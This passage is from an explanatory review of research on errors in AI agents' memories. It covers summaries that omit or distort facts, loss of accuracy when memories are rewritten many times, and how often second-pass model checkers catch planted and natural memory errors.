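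The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The limit on actions probably contributed to the failures, since an agent that had to repeat a few steps could run out of actions.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check the summaries for each item. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol also labeled the errors in the summaries used in failed runs. Some of these runs ran out of actions, and others ended early, usually with a wrong result.

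| Error in the summary | Runs that ended early | Runs that used up their actions |
|---|---|---|
| Important fact missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Open hypothesis presented as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Progress lost or misreported | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Goal or constraint changed or lost | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Settled question dropped or reopened | 0.0% | 3.6% |
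| Any of these | 92.5% | 85.8% |

The most common error in runs that ended early was a form of status loss, in which the summary presented an open hypothesis as settled. In one task, all twelve summaries kept the central fact, but the agent's success depended on how certain the summary made that fact sound. Among failed runs, the agent repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often when the summary omitted an important fact. These comparisons leave out successful runs, whose summaries may have contained many of the same errors, so they don't show how much each error contributed to failure.

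### Why published rates differ

The error rate depends heavily on the unit counted. In CompAct-Bench, 5.6% of items were distorted, but each task had 28 items, so summaries averaged between one and two distortions each. Counting summaries with at least one error would give a far higher rate from the same data. The 97.7% from Ha and colleagues is a share of errors rather than of memories, so it doesn't measure how often a system writes something false.

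Papers can use the same name for different measures. *NLPG* (2026) lists a "Memory Accuracy" of 92.2% for Memobase on HaluMem, but Chen and colleagues give its accuracy as 32.3%. The 92.2% is Chen and colleagues' score for only the entries whose subjects appear in the reference list.

Error rates also depend on whether omissions count. In both HaluMem's update test and CompAct-Bench, omissions greatly outnumber wrong statements, so a study that checks only what a memory contains will find far fewer errors. Omissions also depend on how much the history is compressed, and a model that could keep more than a tenth of it would probably omit less.

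The evidence shown to the judge can change the verdict on a single memory, as it did with Tim's violin, and it can also change the overall rate, as it did when Min and Chen excluded the user's instruction.

The domain affects how much harm an error does. In CompAct-Bench's programming tasks, the agent could inspect the files it had already edited. When the researchers interrupted these tasks a quarter of the way through, the agent succeeded slightly more often without a summary (66.7%) than with one (64.0%). In search tasks, where most of what the agent had learned existed only in the history, a summary raised success by 26 to 27 percentage points.

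Scores based on answers also vary with the questions and the models. The memory system A-MEM answered 56.3% of LoCoMo questions correctly when Ha and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), which used Gemini models and different questions, it scored 88.4%, nearly matching a model that could read the full history. Many systems in that study still lost track of who had said something or in what order facts had changed. Garg and colleagues found little improvement when they used stronger models in existing memory systems, and some scores fell.

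Models assigned nearly all of these error labels. GPT-4o graded the original HaluMem results, GPT-5.2 sorted the errors for Ha and colleagues, and GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the summaries in CompAct-Bench. Some of those summaries were its own, although it couldn't see which model had written each one. People reviewed a sample of the CompAct-Bench labels, but the researchers don't report an agreement rate. Of the studies described here, only Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya had people label every case, and those labels were for failures in answering questions rather than for individual memories.

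## What happens when a memory is rewritten many times?

An assistant that updates its memory every night rewrites it 50 times in under two months. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of spoiling any given fact, regardless of what happened in earlier rewrites. The share of facts that survive n rewrites is then

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If a writer has an error rate of 2% per rewrite, 82% of the facts survive ten rewrites and 36% survive 50. To keep 90% of the facts through 50 rewrites, the writer would need an error rate of about 0.2%. A writer that scores 98% in a test of one rewrite can therefore still lose most of a memory within weeks.

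### Why real losses don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that every fact is equally at risk, but some are more fragile. If half of the facts were safe and the other half had a 4% risk of being spoiled in each rewrite, the first rewrite would still spoil 2% of all facts on average. But 56% would survive 50 rewrites, because the fragile facts would tend to be lost early, leaving mostly safe ones.

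The formula also assumes that earlier errors don't affect later rewrites. But the writer reads the previous memory, so once "might move to Lyon" has become "is moving to Lyon", the next version may add that the user needs an apartment there. Errors can also disappear. In the compaction runs that Min and Chen studied, only 5.3% of unsupported decisions and to-dos were still present three summaries later.

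Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how repeated rewriting affects work documents. They asked 19 models to make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. Recovering the original document perfectly would score 100. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip, 71.5 after ten and, in a longer run, 58.7 after fifty. The damage continued but slowed, since the same proportional damage on every round trip would have brought the score down to about 56 after ten and 5 after fifty.

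About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, while many others did almost no damage. Short tests were also a poor guide to long runs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (91.5 and 91.1), but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten.

Facts can also disappear together. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed ten facts through 108 successive summaries of a programming agent's work. The first summary dropped all ten, and only two of the other 107 contained any of them. Those two contained all ten because one of the agent's file searches happened to bring them back into its context. They disappeared again one summary later.

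### Lessons that get worse with each update

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied memories that hold lessons from completed tasks rather than facts about a user. Their main experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers the rule that turns one colored grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it correct solutions to write lessons from. The model either read all the solutions in a single update or updated the memory after each puzzle and went through the whole set ten times.

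With the memory written in one pass, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. With the streamed memory, it solved 10, or 52.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the accuracy.) In one streamed run, 190 updates left a single entry, which described how to find objects inside a frame and hollow them out. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle that required erasing every object of one color. It applied the entry about frames and failed all ten test grids, although it had passed all ten without memory.

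Repeating the experiment ten times gave a smaller gap, with average accuracy of 70.0% for one-pass memory and 55.8% for streamed memory. The 100% starting point is also flattering, because the researchers had selected puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved. A broader set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
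| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

These puzzles were also selected for being solvable, but GPT-5.4 had solved each one in at least half of its attempts without memory, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why it failed a third of them in all ten runs. The number of puzzles it never solved rose to 11 after the first round and only to 13 after the tenth, while average accuracy fell mainly in later rounds.

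Stronger models also had the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 50 puzzles each. The models managed their own memories through OpenCode, a general-purpose programming agent, and could freely inspect, revise and delete entries.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
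| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Three of the four models finished no better than they had started, but the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, kept part of its gain. The drop from the highest score probably overstates the decline, because scores vary by chance and the researchers picked the highest one after seeing them all.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the lessons go wrong:

- Wrong grouping: The model merges experiences that don't belong together. One lesson about objects inside a frame also told the solver to look for matching shapes outside it and copy their colors, which no type of puzzle required.
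- Lost conditions: A lesson survives without the circumstances in which it applies. GPT-5 nano rewrote a set of lessons for ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries said to always light objects with a desk lamp, which is relevant to only one of the game's six types of task. With these lessons, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 of 48 tasks, down from 41 with the original lessons and close to the 19 it completed with none.
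- Overfitting: The lessons fit the particular examples too closely. When all the puzzles came from one family, the memory still helped on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A rewrite that drops a condition can turn "use a lamp when the task is to examine something" into "always use a lamp". This resembles status loss in a personal memory, where "might move if the job comes through" becomes "is moving".

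To find out which part of the update caused the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each step. The figures in the table are for 400 updates, one after each puzzle, unless marked otherwise.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
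| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Use the original solutions instead of lessons | 76.6% |
| Use no memory | 38.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' table doesn't clearly support their conclusion that rewriting existing lessons does the most damage. Banning rewriting alone added about 7 points, which is no more than the typical variation between repeated runs of the default version. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20, so the model's earlier lessons may have done more harm by influencing new ones than by being rewritten. This benefit disappeared when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so the model also lost useful information when it first wrote each lesson.

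Prompt length can't explain the decline, because adding unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automated search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint", so part of the gain probably came from the model ignoring the memory.

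### Chains of translation and paraphrase

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated rewriting with no new information. Small models translated short texts from English into another language and back, 100 times in a row. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

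The researchers measured factual accuracy by splitting each text into small claims and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Accuracy fell slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai. In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the claims were still supported after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. If every claim had the same chance of being corrupted in each round, losses this large in the first ten rounds would leave almost no claims intact after 100, so the surviving claims were probably less prone to corruption than the rest.

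Translation adds errors that a memory system would avoid by staying in one language. But factual accuracy also declined when the models repeatedly rephrased 30 English news articles, with instructions to preserve their full meaning. The decline had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word, was one of two changes that reduced the damage in the translation chains. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A likely explanation is that a model that almost always makes the same choices soon reaches a version that it reproduces unchanged, including any errors made on the way. However, low temperature increased the frequency of the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured.

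The second was a stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. This fits the results of *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), which studied chains of 50 rewrites. Texts that began very differently drifted toward similar levels of toxicity, positivity and other properties, and the drift was stronger when the instructions were open-ended. The study didn't measure factual accuracy, but its results suggest that repeated rewriting can push texts in a consistent direction rather than at random.

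Both studies used models that are now old, and Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their chains are also harsher than most memory systems, because the model rewrites every sentence in every round.

### Ten nights without a clear decline

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a task much closer to maintaining an assistant's memory. The model had ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it read the day's transcript and its current memory, then added, updated or merged entries. The next day it had only the memory. After the tenth night, it answered 84 questions about what users had said. Zou repeated the experiment with three sets of conversations.

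The model answered 76% of the questions correctly on average. When the memory instead held only the most recent conversation that would fit, the model answered 14% correctly. Recall ranged from 59% to 89% depending on how many nights had passed since the relevant conversation, but it did not trend downward as more nights passed.

This is good evidence against a rapid collapse, but it can't rule out a slow decline. A loss of 2% per night would cut recall by about a sixth between the newest and oldest facts. Each age group contains only about 25 questions on average, so chance variation could hide a drop of that size. The questions also measure whether the model remembers what users said, so they would miss most false statements it added to the memory.

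Zou also tested the effect of errors in the transcript itself. In some runs, a model altered up to 40% of the conversation turns before the nightly rewrite, mostly by changing a name, number or other detail to a plausible alternative. With 40% of turns altered, recall fell to 60%. Opus 5.5 stored many of the false details as fact, even when the correct one appeared elsewhere in the transcript. On questions about details that had both correct and altered copies in the transcript, it answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% when it had read the original transcripts.

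Obvious damage did much less harm than altered details. When Zou corrupted the same share of turns with text from *Moby-Dick*, average recall stayed at 76%. In one of these runs, the memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted, although the prompt never mentioned corruption. A comparable memory from the runs with altered details contained only one such note. Opus 5.5 could reject text that didn't belong in the conversation, but a wrong name or number looked like the correct text around it.

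### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the memories hold different things. A writer can copy a fact about a user, such as the date of a sister's wedding, from one version to the next. A lesson has to cover tasks that the model hasn't seen, so the writer must decide at every update how far it applies. But memories of conversations can also deteriorate. Liu and Zhao found that errors of timing and certainty became more common over successive rounds.

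The studies also rewrite different amounts of text. Under Zou's prompt, entries the model doesn't mention "stay as they are", so a fact could go ten nights with few or no rewrites. In a telephone chain, each step rewrites every fact. The arithmetic at the start of this section should therefore count how often the writer rewrites a particular fact, rather than how often the system updates its memory.

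The amount of space allowed for the memory also matters. Zou let the memory grow sixfold over the ten nights, and the size limit never removed a whole entry. The ALFWorld memory could hold only 50 entries, however much experience it had to cover. In a related run, GPT-5 nano merged all 50 into a single entry in one update, and as a result the agents solved 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 tasks.

The number of updates also varies, from ten in Zou's study to 400 in some of the puzzle experiments. Larger, less frequent updates seem to help. GPT-5.4 ended with 59.0% accuracy when it updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles, and 43.2% when it updated them after each one.

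A better model probably makes fewer mistakes per rewrite, which would help explain why Opus 5.5 did so much better than the small models in the translation chains. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also ended up worse with a memory than without one. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Keeping the original record

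Information theory explains why the original record matters. Let Z be a fact from a conversation, and let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be successive memories, each written only from the one before. Then

I(Z; M₁) ≥ I(Z; M₂) ≥ I(Z; M₃)

where I measures how much each memory reveals about the fact. *ConCise* (2026) uses this argument to compare repeated summaries with notes that a model writes once and never rewrites. A perfect rewrite would lose nothing, but no rewrite can restore what an earlier one dropped unless the fact comes up again. A system that keeps the original can go back to it.

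*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested an agent that had to remember 12 facts from a long document while repeatedly compacting its memory. When the agent could look up facts it had dropped, it recalled about 95% of them, however often it compacted. When each summary permanently replaced the earlier text, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it compacted most often. After a single compaction, the two methods looked the same.

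Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for original records. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of the puzzles when it could consult the original solutions, and its performance did not decline as more of them accumulated. When an agent had both original solutions and written lessons, nearly all of the benefit came from the solutions. Given the choice, agents filled the space for solutions and wrote few lessons. But in ten repeated runs, letting the model decide when to write lessons gave no consistent advantage over forcing it to write them.

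Some of their other tests used records that a model had already condensed. In one, on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 91% of tasks with short accounts of individual past attempts, compared with 57% to 75% with lessons written by three established methods. This result therefore supports summarizing each event once and leaving the summary unchanged as much as it supports keeping raw logs.

Recent history can be a good substitute for a summary when the agent can look up older information again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with keeping only the latest part of the history, using tasks in simulated apps. The two methods performed about equally well until space became very tight. At the smallest limit, agents with summaries completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 42.2% for agents with only recent history.

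Original records keep growing, they may contain private information, and the model can't use them until a search finds the right passage. A compromise is to give the model a short memory for everyday use and keep the original record for checking it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an unalterable log of this kind as a reference for measuring how far a memory has drifted.

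### Errors already in the source

A checker that compares a new memory with the previous one can't detect an error that both contain. Suppose the stored memory is "User is moving to Lyon", although the user only said they might. The user later mentions buying some boxes, and the writer produces "User is moving to Lyon and has bought boxes." The old memory supports the move and the new conversation supports the boxes, so a careful checker would accept the whole sentence. Every later check would accept the move for the same reason.

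Min and Chen's compaction check accepts the previous summary as a source, so it can miss errors that were already in that summary. Comparing the new summary with the app outputs the old one was based on would avoid this, if the system had kept those outputs.

Going back to the original record doesn't help when the record is wrong. In Zou's altered transcripts, the user or the assistant plainly stated the false detail, so a checker looking for its basis would have found one. A checker that read the whole transcript might also have found the correct detail in another turn. It could then detect the conflict, but it would need other evidence to tell which detail was true.

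## Does a second pass catch the errors?

A second pass catches nearly all the errors that researchers plant in short, clear texts. In Liu and Zhao's test, it missed most of the errors that memory writers had made on their own. The gap comes partly from how the tests work and partly from the errors themselves.

### From proposed memory to decision

For the user who "might" move to Lyon, a second pass works as follows:

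1. The writer proposes a memory, such as "User is moving to Lyon in spring for a new job".
2. The system chooses the evidence to show the checker. This may be the passages the writer cited, the results of a search or the whole conversation.
3. The checker reads the memory beside the evidence and answers a question about it.
4. The system turns the answer into a score.
5. It compares the score with a threshold.
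6. It stores the memory, discards it or has a model correct it.

The choice of evidence limits which errors the checker can catch. If a search returns the user's later remark about buying boxes but not the sentence containing "might", the checker can't detect that the hedge is missing from the memory.

A second pass that checks only whether the evidence supports the memory can't catch omissions. The checker in *Verifiable Memory* (2026), which helps train a memory writer, scores each change to the memory from 0 to 4 on four criteria, including whether the change preserves the information needed from its sources.

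To produce a score, the checker can state a number, or it can answer yes or no. In the second case, the system can read the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words just before it answers:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A higher threshold stores fewer unsupported memories but also loses more supported ones.

Replacing a claim in a memory with a weaker-sounding one can introduce a new error. Liu and Zhao point out that the weaker claim doesn't always follow from the stronger one. If a user completed a project, for example, it doesn't follow that the user ever planned it. A corrected memory is a new claim and needs its own check. The two main tests of a second pass avoid this problem because their checkers only accept or reject memories.

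### Averaging five scores

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, had a model rate how strongly the evidence supports a proposed memory, from 0.0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1.0 (fully supported). The system asks the same question five times and stores the memory if

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5 ≥ 0.7

Averaging removes some of the random variation between answers, but it can't help when the model misreads the evidence the same way every time. Using ten answers instead of one raised the share of correct facts in memory by at most about a percentage point. The threshold mattered more. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the share of wrong facts in memory from 6.9% to 1.2%. Raising it further to 0.9 changed nothing, so there must have been few scores between 0.7 and 0.9.

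Those figures come from a synthetic test built on five short texts, including a recipe and a library record. Qwen2.5-32B used the texts to write 1,000 correct facts and 1,000 wrong ones. The wrong facts contained altered numbers, added negations or replaced names, and some ended with "which is incorrect". The checker kept every correct fact, and the share of wrong facts fell from 50% to 1.2%. Zhang and Li regard this result as an upper bound, partly because the same family of models wrote the test and checked it.

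They also planted errors in two sets of real conversations. LoCoMo contains long exchanges between friends, and Multi-Session Chat (MSC) contains shorter ones in which each speaker has a short list of personal facts. A model changed one detail in each true fact. For example, "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became a claim that she had moved from Germany. Another prompt turned the true and false versions into chat messages. The memory system extracted a fact from each message, and the checker compared it with existing memories.

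Half of the proposed facts were again wrong. After filtering by Qwen2.5-32B, 34.1% of the accepted facts were still wrong on LoCoMo and 36.7% on MSC. The model behaved very differently on the two datasets despite these similar results. On LoCoMo, it accepted 58% of the correct facts. Because the test contained equal numbers of correct and wrong facts, the published figures imply that it also accepted about 30% of the wrong ones (0.58 × 0.341 / 0.659).

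| Checker | LoCoMo: false acceptance | LoCoMo: retention | MSC: false acceptance | MSC: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 58% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 68% | 44% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 60% | 34% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% | 52% | 63% | 95% |

On LoCoMo, the checkers rejected most of the wrong facts but also a third to a half of the correct ones. On MSC, they kept nearly all the correct facts and let through a third to two-thirds of the wrong ones. Zhang and Li attribute the low retention on LoCoMo to facts that speakers only implied or spread over many turns, whereas MSC speakers state their personal facts outright. (Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rose from 0.4 to 0.8 as memory filled, so their results aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

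This test makes some errors easier to catch than they would be in real use. Zhang and Li put the correct facts into memory beforehand, so a checker judging "Germany" could find the correct "Sweden" already there. In real use, the correct fact may be missing because the model that wrote the memory got it wrong.

The test measures whether the checker detects conflicts with older memories, rather than whether a new memory is faithful to the latest message. The altered message gives Germany as the country Caroline moved from, so a writer that records this has copied its immediate source correctly. A user who corrects an old mistake would create the same conflict, and a strict checker would reject the correction.

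The test counted some accepted statements as errors when they contained none. One altered message gave a false date for a dance class, but the writer left out the date and proposed "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", which the checker gave a score of 1.0. The real false acceptance rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table. Some rejections were also clearly wrong. The checker gave a score of 0.0 to the correct statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the closest memory was a longer sentence about someone else's interest in engineering.

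### Errors made by real memory writers

Liu and Zhao tested checkers on unaltered memories. They took 400 that two writing systems had produced from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. Using the earlier conversation, they could judge 391, of which 313 were supported and 78 were unsupported or contradicted.

Three open models, Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, then acted as checkers in three settings. In the first, the checker saw only the passages the writer had cited. In the second, "more history", it also saw up to 12 passages a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation. The third added a list of everything that had to be true for the memory to be correct. The table's last column covers 112 supported memories whose cited passages were not enough to establish them.

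| Checker | Setting | False acceptance | Retention | Retention with incomplete citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen | More history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | More history and list | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma | More history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemma | More history and list | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
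| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama | More history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama | More history and list | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The combinations stored between 59% and 90% of unsupported memories, a rate called false acceptance. A checker that accepted memories at random would have equal false acceptance and retention, so the gap between the two measures how well a checker distinguishes supported memories from unsupported ones. With more history and the list, the gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 14 for Qwen and 9 for Llama.

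Qwen's retention stays near 90% because Liu and Zhao used separate conversations to tune its threshold, allowing it to reject at most a tenth of the supported memories. Without tuning, Qwen accepted 96–99% of the unsupported memories. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also reject more supported memories. Gemma and Llama gave nearly all-or-nothing scores, which left no useful threshold to tune. For those two models, the system accepted a memory whenever "yes" was more probable than "no".

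These rates are imprecise because they come from only 78 unsupported memories. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's 76.9% runs from about 66% to 85%. Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The checkers were also mid-sized models that had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Most of the reference labels came from models too, but those models worked through each memory point by point. If the labels are right, this more detailed procedure can find errors that a quick yes-or-no check usually misses.

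### What this does to 1,000 memories

Let b be the share of proposed memories that are unsupported, F the false acceptance rate and R the retention. The unsupported share of what the system stores is then

bF / (bF + (1 − b)R)

About a fifth of the memories in Liu and Zhao's sample were unsupported. The next table therefore uses 1,000 proposed memories, 200 of them unsupported, and applies the results they got with more history and the list.

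| Checker | Unsupported memories stored | Supported memories stored | Unsupported share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| Qwen | 154 | 726 | 17.5% |
| Gemma | 118 | 751 | 13.6% |
| Llama | 177 | 779 | 18.5% |

Qwen blocks 46 unsupported memories but also loses 74 supported ones, so the unsupported share falls only from 20% to 17.5%. This is worthwhile only if storing an unsupported memory does at least 1.6 times as much harm as losing a supported one. Gemma does better, blocking 82 unsupported memories and losing 49 supported ones.

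A checker with Qwen's retention would need a false acceptance rate of about 19% to bring the unsupported share down to 5%, and none of the three came close to that rate.

### Showing the checker more history

More history most clearly helped checkers keep supported memories that had incomplete citations. The passages that writers cited did not support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. When Liu and Zhao added passages from the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60% of these memories. A system that relies only on the writer's citations would therefore treat many sound memories as errors.

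The same passages also helped the checkers. Gemma kept 58.0% of these memories when given only the citations and 95.5% when given more history. Qwen and Llama improved by about 12 percentage points each.

But more history didn't reliably help the checkers reject errors. Qwen accepted slightly fewer false memories, while Gemma and Llama accepted more. A longer selection of passages is more likely to include the evidence for a true memory, but also something that makes a false one look plausible.

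### False links between true facts

Liu and Zhao studied this problem with 70 sets of constructed examples. Each set contained a valid memory and an invalid one, with the evidence either in one place or spread over several passages. When the memory was invalid and the evidence was spread out, the passages made each part of the memory plausible, but nothing supported the link between the parts.

Qwen detected only 8.6% of these false links when it judged the memory as a whole, and 11.4% when it also had a list of requirements. The instructions can't explain these low rates, because even the simpler prompt included the rule that "the evidence must license the relation itself, not merely each side separately".

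Several control tests show that Qwen used the passages to reach its verdicts. When Liu and Zhao removed all the evidence for a valid memory, Qwen rejected the memory in 88–100% of cases, depending on the form of the question. When they removed only redundant evidence, Qwen never changed its verdict. It also rejected nearly every memory that a later passage explicitly corrected.

Another test replaced the plausible passages beside a false memory with irrelevant ones of the same length in the same positions. When Qwen judged the memory as a whole, it accepted 88% of the false memories with the plausible passages but only 10% with the irrelevant ones. Qwen accepted the link because the facts around it fitted together. The distance between passages can't explain the failure, since it was the same in both versions.

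Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox. Of the 201 memories that their own citations supported, 39 depended on more than one passage. A checker has to combine evidence to recognize these as valid, but doing so also leads it to accept combinations that the conversation never established.

A common remedy is to split a memory into separate claims and check each one, but splitting can remove the error before the check. For example, the memory about moving to Boston because of a new job becomes one claim about the move and another about the job, and neither includes the causal link. In a test of 512 constructed memories, Qwen caught 16.5% of the unsupported links this way, while Gemma and Llama caught none.

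Other ways of presenting the memory helped some models and hurt others. Writing out both the claims and the links between them let Qwen catch 59.5% of the unsupported links while keeping 94.9% of the valid memories that needed several passages. With the same format, Gemma rejected all 39 of those valid memories. When another method turned each memory into questions about who did what, Gemma caught 97.5% of the unsupported links but kept only a fifth of the valid memories that needed several passages.

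The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the method. After Liu and Zhao chose the best of nine prompts for each method, three methods scored within two points of one another on Qwen. The ranking was different on Llama.

### The cost of checking more details

Thorough checking can also cause a system to lose good memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and, without changing the memories, added two or four details to the list that the checker had to confirm. They had separately established that each added detail was true.

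| Checker | Accepted with no added details | With two | With four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | – | 35.5% |

When Qwen had four more details to confirm, its verdicts barely changed, but its scores fell for 98.7% of the memories. With a stricter threshold, it could have rejected many of those memories.

Liu and Zhao see this as noise that builds up with each additional check, which is plausible, but the design allows another explanation. The added details came from other memories of the same conversation, yet the prompt presented them as claims that this memory made. The evidence also stayed the same, so it may not have covered every added detail. Some of the rejections by Gemma and Llama could therefore be reasonable responses to a confusing request. The experiment shows that a longer checklist can sharply reduce retention,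 but the effect would probably be smaller if the checklist accurately described the memory.

### After the decision

A check covers only the version of the memory that the checker saw. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and counted changes in when something happened and in whether it was planned, uncertain or done.

| Writer | Timing changed: first version | Timing changed: round 4 | Status changed: first version | Status changed: round 4 |
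|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The memories and the writers' settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Still, even if a memory passes its first check, its meaning may change considerably after a few rewrites.

Checking every rewrite can also delete supported memories. If Qwen kept 90.7% of them at each of ten rewrites, with each decision independent, and the system deleted the rest, only 38% would survive. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because a memory that passes once is more likely to pass again, but the loss could still be large. Keeping the previous version when the checker rejects a rewrite would avoid most of this loss.

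Liu and Zhao also measured the harm from both kinds of mistake. They gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none at all, then asked a question that depended on it. Across the three models, the failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted memory than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no memory. These effects are so large because each question targeted the affected detail and the model had no better source. The results show that models rely heavily on memory, but not how often a bad memory would matter in ordinary use.

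### Planted errors and natural ones

In their *Mycelium* survey of error-detection tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish three ways to obtain errors. Researchers can collect the mistakes that models make in normal use, create conditions that provoke mistakes (such as withholding a document needed to answer a question), or plant errors of their own. Planted errors take less work to obtain and come with exact labels. But the mix of planted errors depends on how they were produced, so a checker's score on them may not carry over to natural errors.

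The next table uses Liu and Zhao's results to compare how many errors the same three checkers caught when each judged a memory as a whole. The natural errors are from the setting with more history.

| Checker | Constructed false links caught | Natural unsupported memories caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 60.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemma | 93.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama | 59.5% | 10.3% |

Besides having a different origin, the constructed set contains only one type of error and arranges its evidence differently. But the checkers rejected few valid memories in either set, so greater strictness on one set can't explain the gap. In a smaller test, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar contrast. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of constructed bad memories and 30% of those an extraction model produced.

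Planted errors can be hard to catch, however. In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) altered supported memories by inserting a negation, reordering words or replacing a detail with one that wasn't in the source. A checker based on a Qwen model accepted 72 of the 179 altered memories, or 40%, and rejected 3 of the 60 originals. Qwen missed about nine in ten of the false links that Liu and Zhao spread over several passages.

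How hard an error is to catch therefore depends less on who made it than on how well it fits the evidence. A wrong number in a recipe conflicts with the text beside it, but the false details in natural memories often have some basis in the conversation, such as a real hobby attached to the wrong person. A checker may also miss the same things the writer missed, especially when both are the same model.

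The best method can also depend on the test. In Zhang and Li's synthetic test, reading the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" eliminated every wrong fact with Qwen2.5-32B and was about 12 times as fast as averaging five answers. On LoCoMo, which uses conversations, it left 40.0% of the stored facts wrong, compared with 34.1% for averaging.

### Stronger checkers

More capable models might do much better than the mid-sized ones in these tests. The most direct evidence is Kwon's small test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50% of an extraction model's 20 bad memories and Haiku caught 30%.

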